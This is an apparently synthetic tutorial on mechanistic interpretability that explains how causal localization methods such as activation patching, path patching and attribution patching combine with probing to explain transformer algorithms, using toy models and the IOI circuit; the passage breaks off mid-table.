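# Explaining a Model's Algorithm by Combining Causal Localization with Decoding

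## Why explaining a model's algorithm takes two kinds of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output, using the network's internal activity as evidence. Developers design a language model's training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the method the finished model uses to add two numbers or pick a pronoun. Researchers have to recover that method afterwards, using two kinds of tools. Causal tools change an internal activation and measure the effect on the output, which shows which parts of the network a behaviour depends on. Decoding tools read information out of activations or weights, which suggests what the network represents there. An explanation of the model's algorithm, meaning the steps from prompt to answer, draws on both.

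### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then reads from the vectors and adds to them through attention heads and an MLP block. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives an attention weight to the current position and each earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at those positions. It transforms the sum and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the parameters that determine where a head attends from those that determine what it copies from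 there, so a researcher can study the two separately.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons. Each neuron has an input vector that detects a pattern and an output vector that the block adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires.

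GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 and a favourite object of study, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, accordingly describe it as a graph of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. At the last token of a prompt, its final residual stream r is a plain sum:

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

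Here e is the token's starting vector, a₁ is the combined output of the heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP block, and so on. The model then takes the dot product of r with a learned vector u(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. Since r is a sum, the logit is one too:

logit(w) = e·u(w) + a₁·u(w) + m₁·u(w) + … + m₁₂·u(w)

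(The formulas leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that for a fixed input it mostly just reweights the terms.)

The sum lets researchers describe how much one component directly raises or lowers one word's score, where a component is any part of the network they can intervene on separately. It shows only these direct effects, but the terms also depend on each other. For example, the model computes m₅ from a stream that already contains a₁ to a₅, so removing an early head changes that head's own term and may change many later ones.

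A component writes a long list of numbers, and single numbers in that list rarely mean much. The architecture doesn't give the individual coordinates of the residual stream a special status, so researchers usually look for information along a direction, which is a fixed combination of coordinates. Neurons are better candidates for having one meaning each, because the nonlinear function acts on them one by one, but they often have several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they use the word feature for a direction or other structure in activation space that corresponds to a single concept. They work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, though it has known exceptions.

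A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to be responsible for a behaviour. Two components are connected when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Rai and colleagues give the example of a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. Given "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model predicts "urs". The earlier head records in the residual stream that "urs" came after "D". The later head reads this record at the second "D" and raises the logit of "urs".

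### Location, meaning and interaction

That description contains three claims. The first is about location: the behaviour depends on these two heads. The second is about meaning: the earlier head's output represents which token came before. The third is about interaction: the later head uses that output to find the right token and copy it. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A circuit-level explanation includes all three, because it consists of a circuit and a statement of what each part represents and how the parts compute the answer.

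A constructed example shows how causal localization and decoding can give different results. Suppose a toy model continues "The keys near the doors" with "are" and "The key near the door" with "is". It has two attention heads, which write to two coordinates of its residual stream, c₁ and c₂. Head A sets c₁ to +1 if the second word of the phrase ends in "s" and to −1 otherwise. Head B sets c₂ by the same rule applied to the last word. The output step gives "are" a logit of 2c₁ and "is" a logit of −2c₁, and does not use c₂. The logit difference, the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", is therefore 4c₁, which is +4 for the keys phrase and −4 for the key phrase.

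Suppose a researcher who does not know this design starts with activation patching, a causal tool that replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt. When the researcher runs the model on the "keys" phrase but swaps in head A's output from the "key" phrase, the logit difference falls from +4 to −4. The same swap on head B leaves it at +4. The researcher can correctly conclude that head A accounts for the whole difference on this pair of phrases.

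The researcher knows that information travels from the second word through head A to the verb, but not what that information is. It could be that the subject is plural, that the second word ends in "s", or that the second word is "keys". The two phrases differ in all three respects, so each possibility predicts the same +4 and −4.

Suppose the researcher instead starts with decoding and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to detect whether the subject is plural. In each training phrase, the two nouns are either both singular or both plural, so a probe that reads only c₂ scores 100%. Yet setting c₂ to zero leaves the logit difference at +4, so the model doesn't use the information in c₂. A probe on c₁ would also score 100%, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the coordinate that drives the verb from the one that has no effect on it.

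### The same gap in trained models

The problem with head B also occurs in trained models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a published probe that detects truthfulness in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They split the activations into features and compared those most aligned with the probe to those the model's output depends on. The two groups overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating (removing the contribution of) features that both the probe and the model used flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with about 6% for equally large sets of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Ablating the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading. This result covers one probe on one model, but truthfulness is a property that people would like to monitor.

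The gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses seems to vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could recover a concept's parent category, and whether the directions it found could control the model's word predictions. Accuracy ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across four models, and the causal score was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but low causal influence. Decodable information is therefore sometimes a decent guide to what a model uses, but we can't tell from accuracy alone when it is.

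*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when the main task does not need them. The information in head B of the toy model is incidental in the same way.

Some purposes do not require both kinds of evidence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) accept that a correlated signal may be enough if the correlation holds on the inputs where people will rely on it. A monitor that flags suspicious activations can use such a signal, but correlation is not enough to explain the algorithm, because an explanation has to identify what caused the output.

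### Where the two families came from

Reading the contents of a network is the older practice. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. That paper inspected every weight and activation of a small network and labelled the rules it found. Networks soon grew too large for this, and in the 2010s probes replaced much of the manual inspection. Barez and colleagues date the peak of probing to 2016–2019. Researchers catalogued a wealth of information present in activations but did little causal testing of whether the models used it.

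Two lines of work from 2020 changed what researchers expected of an explanation. In the first, Olah and colleagues studied circuits in the vision model InceptionV1, tracing how its neurons build on one another. They give seven arguments that certain neurons are curve detectors. Some concern what the neurons respond to. Images that make them fire strongly show curves at the expected angle, and rotating such an image shifts the response to the neuron for the next angle. Other arguments concern how the parts work together. The weights that feed a curve detector implement a recognizable detection procedure, later neurons for circles and spirals use its output, and a version with every weight set by hand behaves much like the original. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons might still, rarely, respond to something else.

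The other line applied causal mediation analysis to language models. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a drug may affect a patient directly and also indirectly, for example by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes for "man".

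Vig and colleagues applied the same idea to attention in GPT-2 small, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people with stereotyped jobs. Intervening on only 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. This located the effect for those sentences but didn't show what the heads were doing. To find out, they inspected where the three most influential heads attend. One attended to the person whom the stereotype favours, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person.

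Later surveys made this division explicit. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues sorts methods into those that localize behaviour and those that decode information, and it treats both as necessary for fully understanding a prediction. Rai and colleagues similarly pair localization with interpretation and call the combination an algorithmic-level explanation. Mueller and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an algorithm is a complete causal graph of how the model will generalize, so a list of labelled heads is not enough.

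Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition (breaking the network into parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (testing the proposal). When validation fails, the researcher improves either the parts or the descriptions. They add that researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions, so this revision matters in practice.

### The loop in outline

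Together, these schemes give a loop of five steps: frame, locate, read, test, revise. Researchers frame a question by choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success. They then locate the components that affect this measure and read them by proposing what information they carry. To test the proposed algorithm, they derive a falsifiable prediction from it and check whether it holds. They then revise whatever the test has refuted. The order of locating and reading can vary. Sharkey and colleagues contrast starting from components and looking for their roles with starting from a concept and looking for the components that match it. Published papers tend to show only the final description, so readers can't see how many rounds it took.

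In the toy model, framing supplied the two phrases and the logit difference, and patching identified head A. A probe on head A's output then predicts with perfect accuracy whether the subject is plural. Both kinds of evidence fit the obvious account that head A copies the subject's number and the output step picks the verb to match. But under that account "The bus near the door" should give −4, because its subject is singular, and the model gives +4, so the account is wrong. Head A stays in the account because patching showed that the verb depends on it, but its label has to change. If the new label is "the second word ends in s", then "The children near the door" should produce "is", and in the toy model it does.

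## Choosing the behaviour, the prompt pairs and the measure

In the toy model, only a new prompt, "The bus near the door", showed that the obvious account of head A was wrong. The researcher could have written that prompt before running any intervention. The choice of behaviour, prompts and measure limits what later experiments can find and affects how good a finished circuit looks.

### A behaviour the model performs reliably

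A behaviour is only worth explaining if the model has it. The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose for *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model should give "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

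The test has to cover every answer the task can require. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of the Pythia models, an open family with saved checkpoints. At step 512 the models always preferred the singular verb, so they would have scored 100% on a test with only singular subjects. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". By that measure, no model reached 2% at step 512, while the fully trained Pythia-1b scored 94.8%.

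Researchers must also decide whether to keep prompts the model gets wrong. Dropping them narrows the question to how the model succeeds. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors.

### Writing down rival algorithms

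Next, the researcher lists algorithms that could produce the behaviour and looks for prompts on which they disagree. It is better to do this in advance, since a researcher who has already seen the patching results can usually find a story to fit them. For agreement, three candidates give these predictions:

| Prompt | Use the subject's number | Check whether the second word ends in "s" | Use the last noun's number |
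|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | are |
| The bus near the door | is | are | is |
| The children near the door | are | is | is |

The first two prompts rule out either the last-noun rule or both of its rivals. Only "the bus" and "the children" separate those two rivals from each other, so a dataset of only regular nouns would not distinguish them.

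Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* to examine whether language models predict a program's output from its code or from its comments and names. They wrote 45 triplets of short Python functions. In the first version of each function, the words and code agree. The second changes a word, for example "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead, so in both the words and the code imply different outputs. All four tested models frequently followed the misleading words. Every pair had to produce a conflict in at least one of the models, so the set is suited to finding where the two sources compete but can't show how often ordinary code misleads models.

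### What a counterfactual prompt can locate

Activation patching detects only components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Anything the prompts share stays hidden, however important it is. Suppose the original prompt is "The key to the cabinet" and the measure compares "is" with "are":

- Changing "key" to "keys" reveals components that carry the subject's number to the verb.
- Changing "key" to "lid" reveals almost nothing. The subject is different but its number isn't, so even the heads that carry number have nothing new to pass on.
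- Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" leaves the right answer alone and reveals components through which the nearer noun interferes. This pair is useful for studying mistakes. The errors of the final Pythia-1b occurred where the two nouns differed in number.

None of these pairs can locate whatever tells the model that a verb comes next, because every prompt calls for a verb.

The prompts in a pair also have to differ in the word that determines the correct answer. After "The athlete that the managers", the next verb agrees with "managers", so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs this prompt with "The athlete that the manager". Changing "athlete" to "athletes" would not change the correct verb.

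Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the general point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" locates where the model processes the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates where it represents the language. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) built five kinds of counterfactual for models that write out logical deductions. Two of them change which rule the model should apply next, one by rewriting the rules and the other by changing the premise the model has just selected, so researchers can look separately for the heads that respond to each change.

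Most patching copies an activation to the same token position in another run, so paired prompts need the same number of tokens. Yao and colleagues therefore used only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both forms.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its word vectors instead of changing a word. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two approaches in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect across MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced subject. On IOI, a head that normally helps appeared harmful when they used noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend replacing words. The choice among realistic counterfactuals may matter less in some cases. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds for a protein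 language model and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than it affected the mechanism.

### Four measures of the output

**Logit difference**, the measure used for the toy model, is the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by that of a chosen wrong answer. A difference of 3.5, roughly GPT-2 small's average on IOI in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), means the right name is about e³·⁵ ≈ 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Like a logit, it is a sum of direct contributions from the components. The measure hides anything that raises or lowers both logits equally, such as a head that makes the model expect some name. It can also falsely suggest recovery, because in a run that favours the wrong answer, damaging the model at random tends to lower that answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

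**Probability** of the right answer does reflect the effect of components that favour names in general. On IOI it averages only 49%, even though the right name nearly always beats the wrong one, because much of the probability goes to other words. But equal changes in logits can change probability by very different amounts. With just two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 lifts the right answer from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability could miss components that push against the right answer. When they replaced names in the prompts, they detected one of two such heads in the IOI circuit using probability and both using logit difference.

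**Accuracy** doesn't reflect changes that leave the model's top choice the same. A head whose removal cuts the logit difference from 5 to 1 appears irrelevant, while one whose removal moves it from 0.5 to −0.5 appears responsible for everything. Accuracy is better suited to confirming a finished circuit. Researchers can adapt accuracy for prompts with several correct answers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses prompts about boxes that may hold k objects, and measures how often the correct objects are among the model's k most likely next tokens.

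**KL divergence** compares the whole output distribution P of the intact model with the distribution Q after an intervention:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)], summed over all tokens t

It is zero only when the two are identical, so it detects changes that a comparison of two words misses. It doesn't show whether the model became better or worse at the task, and a large value may come from words unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and when the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most.

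### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, and mean ablation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, often the counterfactual partner, in which case it is a form of activation patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes optimal ablation, which uses a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

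Zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. Later components may depend on the usual output as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what is removed. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names.

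One problem with mean ablation is that the average may be a state that no real prompt produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching.

### Scoring a circuit

Let m(M) be the full model's average score on the chosen measure. Let m(C) be the score with everything outside circuit C ablated, m(M∖C) the score with only C ablated, and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues, following Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define:

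faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, despite the name, because no performance should remain once the circuit is removed.

Wang and colleagues used a more demanding version of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit C, the circuit without K should perform like the model M without K, so |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small. They could not test every subset of 26 heads. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for subsets with large gaps found one of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. They also required minimality, meaning that for each component v there must be some K for which also removing v changes the circuit's performance substantially, so that |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large.

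A constructed model shows how the three criteria differ. It chooses between "is" and "are" using four heads:

- P and Q both carry the subject's number. If either signal arrives, the model moves 3 logits towards the matching verb, and the second signal adds nothing.
- R also carries the number and moves the model 1 logit.
- S writes the same value on every prompt. Without it, the model ignores the other three.

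The model also favours "is" by 1 logit regardless of the heads. On prompts with singular subjects, the logit difference is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. A researcher mean-ablates heads using equal numbers of singular and plural prompts. This erases the signals from P, Q and R but has no effect on S, because its average is its usual value. With all four heads ablated, the difference is 1.

| Circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | m(M∖C) | Completeness |
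|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| P, Q | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| P, Q, R | 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| P, Q, R, S | 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |

P alone seems fairly faithful, but the model does just as well without it because Q compensates. Adding Q to P leaves faithfulness unchanged and greatly improves completeness. Q also passes the minimality test, because removing it after P has been removed lowers the difference from 5 to 2. S fails this test because ablating it never changes anything.

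Under zero ablation, however, S is essential. Keeping P, Q and R but setting S to zero lowers the difference to 1 and the faithfulness of the three-head circuit from 1 to 0. Both results are correct, because S helps explain how the model comes to use number at all, but not how it picks a verb form once S is in place.

### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm. One connection carried only position information, which is identical on every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when testing discovery methods based on resampling, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same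 type of ablation for both the reference circuit and the discovery methods, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

They also rescored the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original evaluation. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while resampling and ablating at every token position lowered it. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

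Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer circuits and methods. Zhang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the hand-built IOI circuit as 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Circuits found by Edge Pruning, an automated method, scored 1.486 under mean ablation and 1.002 under resampling. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a circuit's components instead of only the selected ones, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

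The scope of the ablation can also inflate a score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) leaves all attention heads and the neurons of the first 16 layers intact when it scores circuits of MLP neurons, but its baseline ablates every head and neuron, so a circuit with no neurons could score above zero. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), some sets of heads had high faithfulness under zero ablation even though removing them did relatively little damage, which may reflect redundancy elsewhere in the model.

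A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how it was computed, and comparing scores from papers that computed them differently is risky. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one remedy, a benchmark that fixes the counterfactual for every input. Computing scores the same way makes them comparable, but even a high score does not show what the components represent.

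### Held-out prompts and prompts without a partner

A patching result from one pair of prompts may not hold for other pairs, and an average over many prompts can hide large differences between them. Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness on individual IOI prompts and found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt variations for exploring, since these variations help to show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the proposed algorithm depends on.

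The prompts used for confirmation should also be new. Yao and colleagues searched for components on 400 pairs such as "key/keys to the cabinet" and evaluated their final Pythia-1b circuit on 192 others. Swapping the circuit's activations between the two prompts of a pair had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The figure was 78–89% on three other sentence structures and 82% on 80 natural examples from Wikipedia. The circuit failed when they added an adverb to the end of the prompt, a problem they could not have found by testing only on the original template.

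Testing with new words can be too hard a test for components in early layers. Marks and colleagues found that these components often handle specific tokens, so those identified with one set of nouns may have no role with another. For this reason, they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards.

Many behaviours have no natural counterfactual, and the solution depends on what is missing. If two prompts don't have clearly different next words, a researcher can constrain the answers. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds the same list of permitted answers to "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of".

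If the prompts differ in length, the researcher can hold the response fixed and match positions within it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does this, with KL divergence as the measure. Patching the two groups of tokens it singled out recovered 16.2% of the effect in one model and 19.3% in another, so those tokens account for only a small part of the difference.

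Without a second prompt, a researcher has to compare each activation with zero or an average. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons against a zero baseline, and their main findings held, although they still scored the circuits by comparing the singular and plural verbs. If there were no known alternative answer either, a researcher would have to use a measure such as KL divergence, and would lose the control over what varies that a matched pair provides.

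## Locating the components that matter

Once a researcher has prompt pairs and a measure, they can look for the components responsible for the behavior. Activation patching is the most direct way to do this, and most of the faster methods approximate it.

### Activation patching step by step

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the method on an IOI prompt. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the counterfactual prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The measure m is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" on both prompts. To test one component, the researcher takes three steps:

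1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, but replace the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
3. Measure m at the end of this second run.

Researchers usually rescale the result so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour:

recovery = [m(patched) − m(counterfactual)] / [m(original) − m(counterfactual)]

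Suppose m is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual one, and patching a single head gives m = −0.6. The recovery is (−0.6 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.4. If the two prompts give nearly the same m, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large, so Nguyen and colleagues dropped pairs whose m values differed by less than 0.5.

Nanda patched the whole residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second "John", just before "gave", restored the answer. After a transition around layers 7 and 8, only a patch at the final token did. Information about who gave the bag therefore moves from the second "John" to the final token in those layers. More than one algorithm fits this pattern. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated and pass that result to the final token, or it might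 pass the name itself and compare it with the other names there.

The position of a patch affects what it can show. Nguyen and colleagues patched heads at the tokens they had changed in the prompt, and separately at the token just before the model chose its next premise or rule. They interpret heads that matter at the changed tokens as reading the facts or rules, and heads that matter just before the choice as making the decision. In every model they tested, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the decision heads.

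### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The three steps above describe denoising, which puts original activations into a counterfactual run. Noising instead puts counterfactual activations into an original run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to maintain it.

Two constructed models show how much the results can differ. In both, heads A and B carry a signal about the answer, and the logit difference is either +4 or −4. One model gives +4 if at least one head carries the original signal, while the other gives +4 only if both do.

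| Model | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| One signal is enough | −4 becomes +4 | +4 stays +4 |
| Both signals needed | −4 stays −4 | +4 becomes −4 |

Denoising finds each head when one signal is enough, but misses both heads when the model needs both signals. Noising misses both heads in the first case and finds each in the second, so it is worth running both methods.

"Sufficient" and "necessary" are only approximate here. A head that restores the answer still relies on everything the two prompts share, and a head that seems unnecessary may become essential once another head is removed.

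Nguyen and colleagues ran both tests on groups of heads. Across five models, about 3% of the heads (30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) restored nearly all of the logit difference when the model was choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% of it for the decision to stop adding premises. Noising these heads largely removed the behaviour. Most groups of reading heads had much smaller effects in both tests, perhaps because the models read the same information through several heads.

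### Testing a single connection

Patching a head measures its effect through every later component. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues used a version for IOI that works roughly like this:

1. Save the activations from both prompts.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's counterfactual activation, hold the other heads at their original values, and record what the receiver now computes.
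3. Run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measure m.

Suppose noising head A lowers m from 5 to 1. If changing only the connection from A to B lowers m to 2, and changing only the connection from A to C lowers it to 4, then the connection to B accounts for three of the four lost logits and the connection to C accounts for one. In a real model, the separate effects may not add up to the total.

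Nguyen and colleagues left the other components free to change in step 2, so their score includes indirect influence on the receiver. They caution that a line between two heads in their diagrams shows causal dependence, but not necessarily direct communication. The score also favours receivers with a large effect on the output, because that effect limits how high a receiver's connections can score.

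GPT-2 small has many connections to test, including 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, not counting the MLP blocks. ACDC, an algorithm from 2023, automates the search by working backwards from the output and removing each connection whose corruption barely changes the result. It needs a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every connection. In the Bau Lab course page *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau values ACDC's framing more than its algorithm. The framing is that software can find circuits, and researchers can grade the software against circuits they already know.

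### Faster estimates from gradients

Testing single components also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of m with respect to every activation at once. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so Nanda puts the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times.

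Let a be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ its value from the other run, and δ = a′ − a. The true effect of the patch is m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching assumes that m changes in a straight line:

estimate = δ · ∇m(a)

Suppose an activation a is a single number and m(a) = 4a − a² with the rest of the run fixed. Patching from a = 0 to a′ = 2 changes m from 0 to 4, so the true effect is 4. The slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8. Patching from 2 to 0 has a true effect of −4, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the component appears irrelevant. Nanda found that the estimates were decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

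**Integrated gradients** reduces this error by averaging the slope at n points between the two values:

estimate = δ · (1/n) Σ ∇m(a + (i/n)δ), for i = 1, …, n

In the example, ten points give 3.6, and more points bring the estimate closer to 4. Applied to one component at a time, this method converges on the exact patching effect but needs n backward passes for every component, so practical versions change many activations together. One version moves a whole layer at a time. Another moves the input vectors gradually from one prompt to the other and records every component's slope along the way. Arora and colleagues point out that the input version can be inaccurate because it multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change, which works only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

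**Relevance patching**, or RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching but takes the slope from a linearized copy of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built it from an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its input. The estimate becomes

estimate = δ · ∇m_lin(a)

where m_lin is the measure computed by the copy. The copy turns each nonlinear operation into multiplication by a constant from the actual run:

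- Layer normalization divides by the same number as in the actual run, whatever the patch does.
- The activation function SiLU, which many recent models use, computes x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP keeps σ(x) fixed. At x = −1.28 the SiLU curve is flat, so an ordinary gradient is zero and hides everything that feeds this neuron. RelP uses σ(−1.28) ≈ 0.22 instead.
- Attention weights stay fixed, so only the information that a head copies can vary. Arora and colleagues apply this rule, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out of their experiments.
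- Many MLP blocks multiply two functions of the same input. An ordinary gradient counts such a product twice, so RelP halves it.

The methods differ greatly in cost. For one prompt pair:

| Method | Approximate passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component |
| Path patching | At least one forward pass per connection |
| Attribution patching or RelP | Two forward and one backward for all components |
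| Integrated gradients over inputs | n forward and n backward for all components |
| Integrated gradients over activations | n forward and n backward per layer |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, and RelP had 0.956. For attention outputs, the two methods performed similarly in most models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP was better on every type of component, but its correlations were only 0.55–0.62, so its accuracy on small models may not carry over to large ones. Arora and colleagues found that RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all of their tests on subject-verb agreement, and that it needed one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten.

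### When attribution patching misleads

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined where the errors of attribution patching come from. They split the error into two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. In the one-number example, H = −2 and δ = 2, so the correction is −4 and the estimate falls from 8 to the true value of 4. The remainder is zero in this example because m is quadratic.

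Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network after the patched component. Earlier fixes were based on the assumption that it came from the component itself, for instance from a neuron's activation function. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

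Their correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. One further backward pass gives the product Hδ for a component, so there is no need to compute the whole matrix H. For a large δ, they divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². The next table shows the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

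| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
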